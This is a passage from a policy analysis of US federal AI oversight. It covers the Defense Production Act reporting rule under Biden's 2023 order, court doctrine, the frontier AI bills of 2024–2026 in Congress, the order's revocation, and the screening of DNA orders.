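The more serious objection was to the words "on an ongoing basis". Earlier surveys had covered an industry at one time, while Biden wanted companies to keep reporting indefinitely. Even the one-time surveys had drawn complaints. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush said that using section 705 in peacetime to collect such data from companies would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. His remark has no legal force, but it shows how far Biden later extended the practice.

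### Loper Bright and major questions

Two Supreme Court rulings had made it harder for agencies to rely on broad readings of old statutes, and *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applied those rulings to AI.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court struck down a plan that would have made coal plants cut their output or subsidize cleaner power. The Environmental Protection Agency had based the plan on the phrase "best system of emission reduction" in the Clean Air Act. The Court held that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" to settle a question of major economic or political significance, a rule lawyers call the major questions doctrine. The ruling came sixteen months before the 2023 order, so the order's drafters knew of it.

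The Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, after BIS had sent out its survey and before it proposed the rule. The case was about fishing boats, and the Raimondo it names is Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who was carrying out section 4.2. For forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. After *Loper Bright*, judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still give weight to an agency's view if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistently held.

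BIS could therefore no longer count on courts to defer to its reading of the statute, and a judge looking for consistency would have counted its history of one-time surveys against it. But Congress can still give officials discretion after *Loper Bright*, and under section 705 the president is to collect what is necessary "in his discretion". A judge could apply the new approach and still find that the statute allowed the reports.

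The reports probably did not raise a major question either. Mehra suggested that they might, since compliance could be expensive and delay products. BIS estimated that compliance would take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year, which is the work of two or three full-time employees. The estimate may be low, but the companies affected were among the richest in the world, and the rule did not make them wait for anything.

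A licensing system would have been far more vulnerable to legal challenge. Mark and Scher concluded that the Act could not support licensing or any limit on releasing models, though a generous reading might let the government require reports on large training runs. They thought future administrations should not rely on the Act to regulate AI because the risk of losing in court was too high. No court ruled on the reporting requirement while it was in force, because nobody sued to stop it.

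### The January 2024 survey

BIS issued its survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. That day, Raimondo told an audience at Stanford's Hoover Institution that companies would have to share information and safety data "every time they train a new large language model". Her description was broader than the order, which covered only models above the thresholds. Stanford Emerging Technology Review reported that Raimondo did not say what the government might do with the answers.

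Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released", according to the Associated Press' *AI companies will need to start reporting their safety tests* (2024). The survey could give officials some of that knowledge, but it gave them no power to act if a system turned out to be unsafe.

BIS later wrote that it had collected the information the order required, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* described initial responses from major AI developers and providers of computing power. Commerce has not published the survey's questions, the answers or a list of the recipients. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were likely recipients, since Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) had named all three as companies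 that would have to disclose their work on future large models.

The secrecy has a legal basis in the Defense Production Act, which bars officials from publishing confidential business information collected under section 705 unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defense. Companies have good reason to want this protection, because competitors and thieves could use a list of their training plans and security measures.

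Outsiders have tried to learn more through public records requests. *AI disclosures* (Holmes, 2024) asked for the reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others had filed under section 4.2. The request's public page still listed it as awaiting a response, due August 20, 2024, and contained no company reports. Holmes had sent the request to NIST, although BIS ran the survey. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, requested records on why the administration had invoked the Act. It got no reply from Commerce or NIST and sued for the records on the day BIS issued the survey (Americans for Prosperity, *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach*, 2024).

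The survey may have settled little. In September 2024, more than seven months after sending it out, BIS estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. To support its statement about models in use, it cited a public tracker run by the research group Epoch AI. BIS may have known the exact number and kept it vague to protect the companies. The answers may also have left the matter open, for instance because companies described plans that were still changing.

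The survey required developers to answer questions they could previously have declined. It is unknown whether this changed how they built or secured their models. The leading developers were already red-teaming their models, and no public record shows that any of them tightened security before describing it to the government.

### The September 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule on September 9, 2024, and gave the public until October 11 to comment. According to the bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the rule would help the government assess "defense-relevant capabilities" at the frontier of AI research. The law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) traced the proposal to the order's instruction to use the Defense Production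 Act.

Under the proposal, a company would notify BIS by email every quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, acquiring a large cluster, or planning to do either within six months. The deadlines would be the 15th of January, April, July and October. A developer planning to start a large run in August would have to report it by April 15. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to respond to follow-up questions, though it could ask for more time on the follow-ups.

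A company that stopped doing reportable work would still have to confirm every quarter that it had nothing to report, until it had done so for seven quarters in a row.

The duty would apply to American citizens, permanent residents and organizations, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centers would count as companies. The size of a training run would be enough to require a report, so none of them would have to judge whether a model was dangerous before notifying BIS. This test would be easier to apply than the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which depends partly on what the finished model can do.

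BIS also proposed to ask about more than the order required. Its questions would cover training, weights and red-team results, as the order required, and "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of models or to national security concerns. BIS attributed this last item to section 4.2, which doesn't include it. BIS also wrote that questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics, so a company would not know in advance everything it might have to disclose.

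The rule would have been much stronger than the voluntary commitments developers made to the White House in 2023. As the Institute for Law & AI pointed out, a company that makes a voluntary commitment decides what to share and when. Under the rule, BIS would have chosen the questions, and a company that refused to answer could have faced civil and criminal penalties.

### Comments for and against

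Supporters of the proposal mostly wanted it to require more reporting. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, asked BIS to require companies to disclose unforeseen behavior by a model within one week of discovering it. With quarterly reports, the government could remain unaware of a sudden jump in a model's abilities for months. The institute also wanted the raw data from red-team tests, any anomalous results, and anonymized profiles of the testers. With only a company's summary, officials would have to trust the company's judgment about which results mattered. The institute's *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* also proposed a confidential channel through which employees of AI companies could report directly to the government.

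These suggestions addressed BIS's dependence on companies to describe their own work, which was a real weakness. They would also have made the rule more burdensome, and therefore more likely to prompt a lawsuit.

Opponents disagreed about what was wrong with the proposal. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation told BIS to withdraw it. According to Americans for Prosperity's *AI regulation*, the foundation considered the rule an abuse of a Korean War-era power and held that only Congress should regulate AI. In *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, the National Taxpayers Union wanted Congress to define the Act's permitted uses more narrowly and to require congressional approval for new interpretations.

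Omaar (2024) objected to computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The economist Samuel Hammond had raised a related problem in January, noting that a model can be dangerous without crossing a threshold.

Hammond was right, but computing power has a practical advantage as a trigger for reporting. A developer knows roughly how many operations a run will take before it starts, while nobody can measure a model's abilities until at least part of the training is done. If companies had to report only dangerous models, each would have to judge whether its own were dangerous, and officials might not receive the report until after the run.

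However, a fixed threshold gets worse over time. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a model below 10^26 may match one that was above it a year or two earlier. Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer on each answer, which a count of training operations misses. Commerce was supposed to keep the thresholds up to date for such reasons. But when BIS estimated who would be covered, the only effect of future updates it mentioned was that they might limit the number of additional companies, which suggests raising the thresholds rather than lowering them.

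Based on the comments, the Institute for Law & AI thought a court challenge was unlikely. It expected reporting requirements to stay unless the next administration scrapped the rule.

### Foreign customers of cloud providers

Section 4.2 also covered foreign developers who rent American computers. A company overseas can train a large model without buying advanced chips by paying for time on a cloud provider's machines. Biden told Commerce to propose a rule requiring providers such as Amazon and Microsoft to report these customers if the models could help with cyberattacks. Commerce issued the proposal in January 2024, around the time of the survey.

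| | Reports by developers | Reports on foreign cloud customers |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | US developers and owners of large clusters | US cloud providers |
| Interim trigger | A model above 10^26 operations, or a large cluster | A model above 10^26 operations trained on a large cluster |
| Minimum content | Training plans, security measures and red-team results | The customer's identity and the existence of the training run |
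| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |
| Commerce's proposal | September 2024 | January 2024 |
| In effect by January 2025 | The survey only | Nothing |

A foreign customer could easily avoid such a rule by buying through an intermediary, so the order covered resellers too. An American provider would have to cut off any foreign reseller that did not report its own customers' large training runs. The order also gave Commerce 180 days to propose a related rule requiring resellers to verify their customers' identities and keep records of their names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses. Commerce could grant a provider an exemption for resellers with good security practices.

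The legal basis was also less open to dispute. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president regulate foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency, and President Obama had declared one over malicious cyber activity in 2015. Trump had already used the act to issue an order on cloud services on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, and Biden built on that order. Mehra argued that the major questions doctrine is less of a threat to statutes on foreign affairs.

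The cloud proposal would have given the government less information about safety. It would have revealed that a foreign customer was training a large model, but not how the customer had tested it or protected its weights. It would have been useful mainly for identifying who was training large models on American machines.

### Why neither rule was finished

The survey took BIS 88 days from the signing of the order. The proposed rule took 315, although it fills less than six pages of the Federal Register and keeps most of the order's thresholds. When the comment period closed, BIS had only 101 days left in Biden's term to consider the comments, revise the text and get it through White House review. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a copy of the proposal collected in mid-November, described it as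 not yet final, and it was still not final on January 20, 2025. The cloud rule, proposed more than seven months before this one, did not become final either.

BIS has not explained the delay. The technical questions were new and the agency had other work, including export controls on AI chips, but it had acted quickly on the survey, for which the order set a date. The order also gave Commerce a deadline for proposing the cloud rules, but none for completing a rule. If BIS had published its proposal in the spring of 2024, it might have finished before the election, and Trump would then have had to repeal a final rule as well as revoke the order to end the reporting requirement.

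Trump's revocation of the 2023 order left in place the Defense Production Act and the 2012 delegation, which BIS had also cited as authority for its rule. Lawfare later considered three statutes that might let a president make companies submit models for vetting. It dismissed two fairly easily, leaving only the Defense Production Act. In June 2026, BIS turned to a different power, using an export-control letter that needed no rulemaking.

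## What only Congress can supply: authority, money and penalties

Even a finished reporting rule would only have required developers to answer questions. An agency would need a new statute to make a company test, repair or withhold a model. Members of Congress have proposed such statutes since 2023, but neither chamber had passed one by early December 2026, although the House was nearing a vote on a bill to restrict sales of AI chips to China.

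### What a statute would add to an order

Congress could legally require developers to make their models safe. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law, including the frontier AI laws passed by California, New York and Illinois, requires a developer's safety practices to match the risks of its models. ARI also accused each of the three leading developers of abandoning or working around its own safety commitments over the previous two years. It gave no examples, but companies can usually weaken commitments they wrote themselves.

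A legal duty needs a penalty to enforce it. Under the Defense Production Act, the maximum fine for refusing a demand for information is $10,000, a trivial sum for a frontier developer, though the maximum prison term of one year might worry its executives. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed fines of at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced model outside a federal testing program. Congress can also let injured people sue, which a president cannot do by order. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft bill from October 2026 that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to win damages from developers.

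Government testers have no general right to examine a model before its release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, works under agreements that a developer can decline to sign. The Defense Production Act lets officials inspect a company's records and premises, but the Bureau of Industry and Security used it only to send AI developers a survey.

A statute could also protect developers. In June 2026, according to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of some Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to delay another. ARI called this a de facto licensing scheme and wanted Congress to replace it with a clear procedure for restricting a model. A company would then know the standard it had to meet and how to contest a restriction.

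Statutes also last longer. The 2023 order was in force for less than 15 months. The Biden administration's regulation against Chinese cars, issued in early 2025, may last longer because the annual defense bill would write a ban on Chinese vehicles into law until at least 2042 (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). If the bill passes, a president who wants to admit the cars will have to persuade Congress first. No federal safety requirement for AI models has that protection.

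Even a statute can fail in court. Mark and Scher considered whether the First Amendment would block a law requiring government approval before a model is released. They thought the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably accept an approval system with proper procedural safeguards. A law classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

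### A testing institute without a law of its own

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST after the 2023 order. The institute had no statute of its own and relied on NIST's general authority to develop voluntary standards. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in the March 2024 spending law. Britain had started its equivalent with £100 million.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and gave it a new mission. He didn't need a vote in Congress to do this, and he could have closed the institute in much the same way.

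In July 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, and in September the House Science Committee approved a similar bill. Both bipartisan bills would have established the institute by statute and relied on voluntary testing. Neither reached the floor, and they lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, and Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, tried again in 2026 with S. 3952. Their bill would establish CAISI by statute and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

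If Congress wrote CAISI into law, a commerce secretary could no longer abolish it, and it could more easily recruit people who want to know that their jobs will exist after the next election. It could still run short of money, because Congress usually authorizes a program in one law and funds it separately each year.

### Bills to require testing or licensing

Some members of Congress wanted binding rules before Biden signed his order. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework that would require developers of the most advanced models to get a license from an independent oversight body. In December 2024, with two weeks left in that Congress, Senator Mitt Romney, who was retiring, and four colleagues introduced a licensing bill aimed at biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats.

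| Date | Proposal | Main sponsors | Content | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | Bipartisan framework for AI legislation | Blumenthal (D), Hawley (R) | Licenses for the most advanced models | Outline only |
| Nov 2023 | AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Risk assessments and self-certification for some high-impact uses | Senate committee approved it in July 2024; no floor vote |
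| Apr 2024 | Future of AI Innovation Act | Cantwell (D), Young (R) | A legal basis for the testing institute | Senate committee approved it in July 2024; no floor vote |
| Sept 2024 | AI Advancement and Reliability Act | Obernolte (R), Lieu (D) | A similar center at NIST | House committee approved it that month; no floor vote |
| Dec 2024 | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Romney (R), Reed (D) | Licenses from a new Commerce Department office | Lapsed in January 2025 |
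| Sept 2025 | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Compulsory testing run by the Energy Department | Introduced; no floor vote |
| Early 2026 | S. 3952 | Young (R), Cantwell (D) | A legal basis for CAISI; voluntary testing standards | Introduced; no floor vote |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Trahan (D), Obernolte (R) | Evaluation of advanced models under a new regulator | Trahan revised it without Obernolte |
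| Sept 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | Bipartisan | A duty of care, power to block models, override of state laws | Talks stalled |
| Nov 2026 | SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Government testers inside companies; binding standards | Discussion draft |
| Dec 2026 | MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Licenses before release | Introduced |

The proposals have become stronger. In 2024, the bills that got through committee mostly asked for standards and voluntary tests. By late 2026, the leading proposals would let the government stop a release.

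### The White House framework and the bills of 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House published legislative recommendations, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper (Koonin 2026), described the framework as urging Congress to set a uniform national standard. The White House wanted that standard to override state laws it considered too burdensome. It also advised Congress to leave AI rules to existing agencies rather than create a new federal body to write them. The administration was therefore asking for a statute, but not one that would put a regulator in charge of frontier models.

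Many members went further. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in Congress by September. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte jointly led one of the more prominent bills, the FRONTIER Act. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, thought it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI.

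Senators worked on their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-September that negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models and to override state AI laws. They also wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm.

Two weeks later the Senate talks had stopped. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat working with him, told Semafor that the committee would not act before the November election, so any committee vote would have to wait for the short session afterward. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The article appeared on September 29, the day AI companies signed the Accord at the White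 House.

Cantwell published her own plan a week later. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents it as six principles. NIST would set standards for frontier models, covering risks such as loss of control. Government and outside testers would examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that companies complied. Developers would have to report safety incidents. A committee aide told Roll Call that penalties could be civil or criminal, but that senators still had to work them out. The plan goes much further than the voluntary standards Cantwell had backed in S. 3952 a few months earlier.

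The most detailed texts came after the election. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three on December 4: the revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

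The bills differ in how much they would require. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both would use independent organizations to check models. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. It would also require models to meet government standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

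The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI regulate the research itself. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities or the resources used to develop them. It could also require "meaningful human oversight" of the work, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to forbid fully automated AI research. The sponsors had promised civil penalties and emergency powers in their November outline (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

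It was the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, though only one sponsor was a Republican. Most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after passage, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

All of these bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Hashim and colleagues expected Democrats to control, but Trump could veto them. If he signed the SAFE AI Act in July 2027, most of it would take effect in January 2029, the month his term ends.

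### Where Congress did act

Congress has passed several laws on AI, most of them directed at the government. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, Wiley Rein mentions the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which defines AI in statute, and the CHIPS and Science Act, along with authorizations for NIST's standards work and for federal research. The AI in Government Act set requirements for agencies' own use of AI, but agencies missed many of them.

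The Take It Down Act of May 2025 binds private parties. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress evidently can regulate a harm from AI when the harm is familiar and the victims are easy to identify. But the act mainly affects people who post images and the platforms that host them, and it doesn't require developers to test frontier models.

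Congress has been more willing to restrict chips. Lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to the annual defense bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The House approved its version in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated between the two chambers, and the House could vote on it that week.

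The negotiated bill contains three measures on chips. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, explained their contents:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others as powerful, for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require exporters to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad.
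- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment and press allies to adopt similar controls.

The bill would also make Commerce require a license for remote access to AI chips, a measure aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries. Biden's unfinished cloud rule would have required only reports on such customers.

Section 234 of the same bill, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would set up a pilot program on automated data-security tools for AI systems. The chip measures would constrain Nvidia, equipment makers and Chinese AI companies, but they would not require an American developer to test a model or report an accident.

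### Why the safety bills stalled

Disagreement over state law is a plausible reason for the 2026 stalemate. Cruz told reporters that a federal standard would have to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and the Senate negotiators' draft would have overridden them. Many Democrats want to keep those laws, and the Senate had voted 99–1 in 2025 to drop a ban on enforcing them. Yet the 2024 bills to codify the testing institute would not have overridden state law, and Congress let those bills lapse too. The dispute matters most when a bill is strong enough for Republicans to ask for something in return.

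Party division does not fully explain what happened to the bills in the table. Most had sponsors from both parties, and the defense bill passed the House in July despite an almost even split. In the Senate, Jim Banks, a conservative Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a liberal Democrat, both backed the chip measures. But bipartisan support seems to shrink as safety bills become stricter. Obernolte led the first version of the FRONTIER Act but had not joined the revised one by December, when Trahan said they were still talking.

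The clearest evidence for lobbying comes from the chip industry. In 2025, Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a measure similar to the chip ban from the defense bill. Banks later told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the measure. The restrictions returned a year later, in 2026, and gained support amid a scandal over Nvidia chips reaching China.

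The case is less clear for safety bills because the leading developers have asked for federal legislation. ARI noted that all three had published blueprints, and Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation". A company can support a law in general and still work to weaken it, and ARI thought that none of the proposals then available would ensure adequate safety practices. Company influence may therefore have affected the content of the bills more than whether Congress passed one.

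The simplest explanation for Congress's failure to codify a small testing institute in 2024 is that neither chamber's leaders gave the bills floor time. The speed of the technology makes drafting harder, and Schiff doubted that all his colleagues had kept up with it, but that can't explain this failure, because codifying the institute didn't require predicting what models would be able to do. Measures move faster when a scandal makes delay embarrassing and they can be attached to a must-pass bill. Both conditions held for the chip restrictions in December 2026.

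### Was Congress right to wait?

Koonin gives three reasons to doubt that governments can control AI development, as opposed to particular uses of AI. Inspectors can look for uranium enrichment plants, but a data center training a dangerous model looks much like one forecasting the weather. Countries also tend to abandon agreements that deny them an advantage, so democracies might obey limits that authoritarian rivals ignore. And AI has so many benefits, such as those in medicine and farming, that voters would not tolerate restraint for long. Koonin also doubts that compulsory safety tests would work, because the risks are too broad, people can use one model in many ways, and the technology changes quickly.

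Most of this is an argument against expecting an American law to control AI worldwide. Koonin accepted that domestic oversight can make companies within a country more transparent and accountable, which is much of what the 2026 bills are meant to do. Verification is also easier for frontier models than for the one he described, a 70-billion-parameter model that he wrote could be trained unnoticed on rented machines. The clusters covered by the 2023 order were much larger and would be harder to hide, and officials already know who the main American developers are.

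His point about rivals is harder to answer, because an American license requirement could hold back an American model while a Chinese competitor released a similar one. Export controls may reduce that danger by slowing Chinese developers, but they can't remove it.

Supporters of executive orders can also argue that an order is easier to correct. The 2023 order let Commerce change its reporting threshold for models, and Hawley and Blumenthal reused that threshold in their 2025 bill. If Congress writes a number into law and it becomes outdated, only Congress can replace it, unless the statute lets an agency do so. Even then, Mark and Scher warned that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI, and it was too slow for the BIS reporting rule.

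An order's flexibility can also weaken it. According to Koonin, Trump withdrew a more ambitious draft of the June 2026 order, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI, and then signed a weaker version.

People who oppose waiting point to other industries. Schiff argued that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and had failed. Mark and Scher noted that the United States created its aviation regulator after a deadly midair collision over the Grand Canyon, and passed its main banking reform after unemployment had already peaked in the Great Recession. They feared that an AI disaster might leave no chance to correct the mistake.

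Waiting had some value for the most detailed rules. The SAFE AI Act covers models that companies use only internally and research that AI systems do themselves, and a licensing law written in 2023 might well have missed both. The case for waiting is much weaker for incident reporting, a legal basis for CAISI and a steady budget, which would be useful under almost any later system. A regulator also needs time to hire testers and write standards. If Congress had codified the institute in 2024, CAISI would have had two years to prepare for the powers the SAFE AI Act would give it.

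## What was left after the 2023 order was revoked

Congress had not written the 2023 order into law, so President Trump could revoke it on his own, and he did so on January 20, 2025. The revocation provides a rough test of the order's effects, because anything an agency or company did only because of the order should have stopped or slowed afterward. Many of the government's measures outlived the order, some in altered form. AI developers published more safety frameworks after the revocation than before it. Several also published safety reports on new models late or not at all, but this practice began while the order was in force.

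### One entry on a list of 78

Trump revoked the order in "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" (Federal Register, 2025). The order was entry 59 on its list of 78 orders and memoranda from Biden's presidency. By comparison, Trump revoked eleven of Obama's orders in 2017, his first year as president. He opened the 2025 document with complaints about diversity programs, border policy and climate regulation, without mentioning AI.

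Revoking an order cancels the president's instructions but doesn't undo what agencies have already done in response. Trump therefore told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review all government actions under the 78 revoked items and to "rescind, replace, or amend" them as appropriate. Three days later he gave his advisers the narrower task of identifying actions under the 2023 order that conflicted with his new AI policy or stood in its way, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*. Mondaq's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, a law firm's note from the same month, described what would happen to specific projects as unclear.

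| Measure linked to the 2023 order | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Compulsory reports on large training runs | The president's instruction ended; BIS did not finish its rule |
| Tasks that agencies had not completed | Ended, unless another law or order required them |
| Budget office's memo on agencies' use of AI | Rewritten in April 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Renamed in June 2025, with a new mission |
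| Framework for screening DNA orders | Replaced in November 2026 |
| NIST's guidance on generative AI | Stayed available |
| Testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Stayed in effect |
| Pilot program giving academic researchers computing time | Continued |
| Agencies' inventories of their AI uses | Continued |

Finished guidance survived most easily. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) had called for NIST to write a companion to its AI risk framework on generative AI, and another on secure software development. NIST published both in July 2024. They needed no further instruction from the president, and companies had little reason to lobby for their withdrawal because following them was voluntary. Trump's officials did, however, ask NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity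 and climate change from the older risk framework.

Anthropic and OpenAI had signed the testing agreements in August 2024 and were willing to continue them, so ending them would have taken a deliberate decision and gained the administration little. A statute required the inventories, so revoking the order did not end that requirement.

Staff were easier to lose than documents. Biden's order had started a drive to recruit AI specialists, and new federal employees usually serve a probationary period in which an agency can dismiss them easily. In February 2025 the administration began dismissing probationary employees across the government. An agency could keep its AI guidance online but lose the specialists needed to apply it.

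The reporting requirement had none of these protections. BIS had not issued a final rule, the companies had not asked for one, and the officials who had drafted the requirement now worked for a president who had campaigned against the order.

### How long executive orders usually last

Presidents leave most of their predecessors' orders alone. They have formally revoked about a quarter of the roughly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and early 2021, many of them decades after the orders had stopped mattering.

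Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* reports that orders issued when the president and Congress are in conflict tend to last longer. She attributes this to higher quality and wider agreement. A president facing a hostile Congress has reason to avoid an extreme order, and a moderate order gives the next president less to object to.

Her evidence comes from a 2017 study of orders issued between 1937 and 2013. She used a Cox model, a statistical method common in medical research on how long patients survive. For an order still in force, the model estimates the risk of revocation in a given year:

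risk = baseline risk × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + ...)

Each x is a circumstance, such as whether the sitting president belongs to the other party, and each b measures how much it affects the risk. A b of 0.2 would raise the yearly risk by about 22 percent. The model also included war, inflation, the president's popularity, the length of the order and whether the New York Times had covered it. Revocation was more likely when the sitting president disagreed with the one who had issued the order.

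Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, rechecked this work and found that the original dataset lacked 20 revocations and credited 65 others to the wrong president. Correcting these errors left the results much the same. The larger problem was that adding or dropping control variables could reverse most of the results. A single 1986 order, in which Reagan revoked more than 360 obsolete orders, accounted for about 23 percent of all revocations, and the main effects weakened without it. The finding about disagreement between presidents held up best, while the protective effect of a hostile Congress is less certain.

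Lowande and Poznansky's own explanation is that some orders produce results a successor can't easily undo. In 2015 Obama recalled certain military equipment from local police forces. Trump revoked that order in 2017, but the police did not get the equipment back because the government had already scrapped much of it. In Michigan, for example, the National Guard had blown up armored vehicles for target practice. Presidents had revoked 21 percent of the orders that moved or committed people, property or money, compared with 30 percent of the rest.

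Under Lowande and Poznansky's coding rules, setting up a task force or asking for recommendations does not count as hard to reverse, and the 2023 order mostly did such things. Republicans held the House when Biden signed it, which on Thrower's account should have helped it last. But the next president was a Republican whose party controlled both chambers. In the simplest version of Lowande and Poznansky's model, an order with these features has about a 20 percent chance of being revoked during the next presidential term. The chance would have been about 13 percent if the Democrats had kept the presidency and won both chambers.

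The general pattern would not have led anyone to expect this revocation. Trump's AI orders of 2019 and 2020 also passed to a president from the other party, but Biden left them in place. He did not object to funding AI research or asking agencies to list their AI systems. The 2023 order was much better known, and Trump had promised to repeal it. The attention that helps a safety order influence companies may also make the next president more likely to revoke it.

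### Screening DNA orders

One safety measure from the 2023 order, the screening of synthetic DNA purchases, survived the change of president and ended up stronger, though very late. Laboratories can buy synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. Under screening, the supplier checks each requested sequence against known dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it.

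Biden put DNA screening in an AI order because AI tools can now help design new sequences. A design is harmless until someone makes the physical DNA, so the supplier can stop a dangerous order whichever AI model the customer used. But the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* cites a NIST warning that current screening tools could miss AI-designed sequences.

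The government had recommended screening in voluntary guidance since 2010, and suppliers had built their own standards on that guidance. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), officials revised the guidance in 2023, and the 2023 order then made it a condition of funding. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the details in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) on April 29, 2024, six months after Biden signed the order. Anyone who took federal money for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that complied with the framework.

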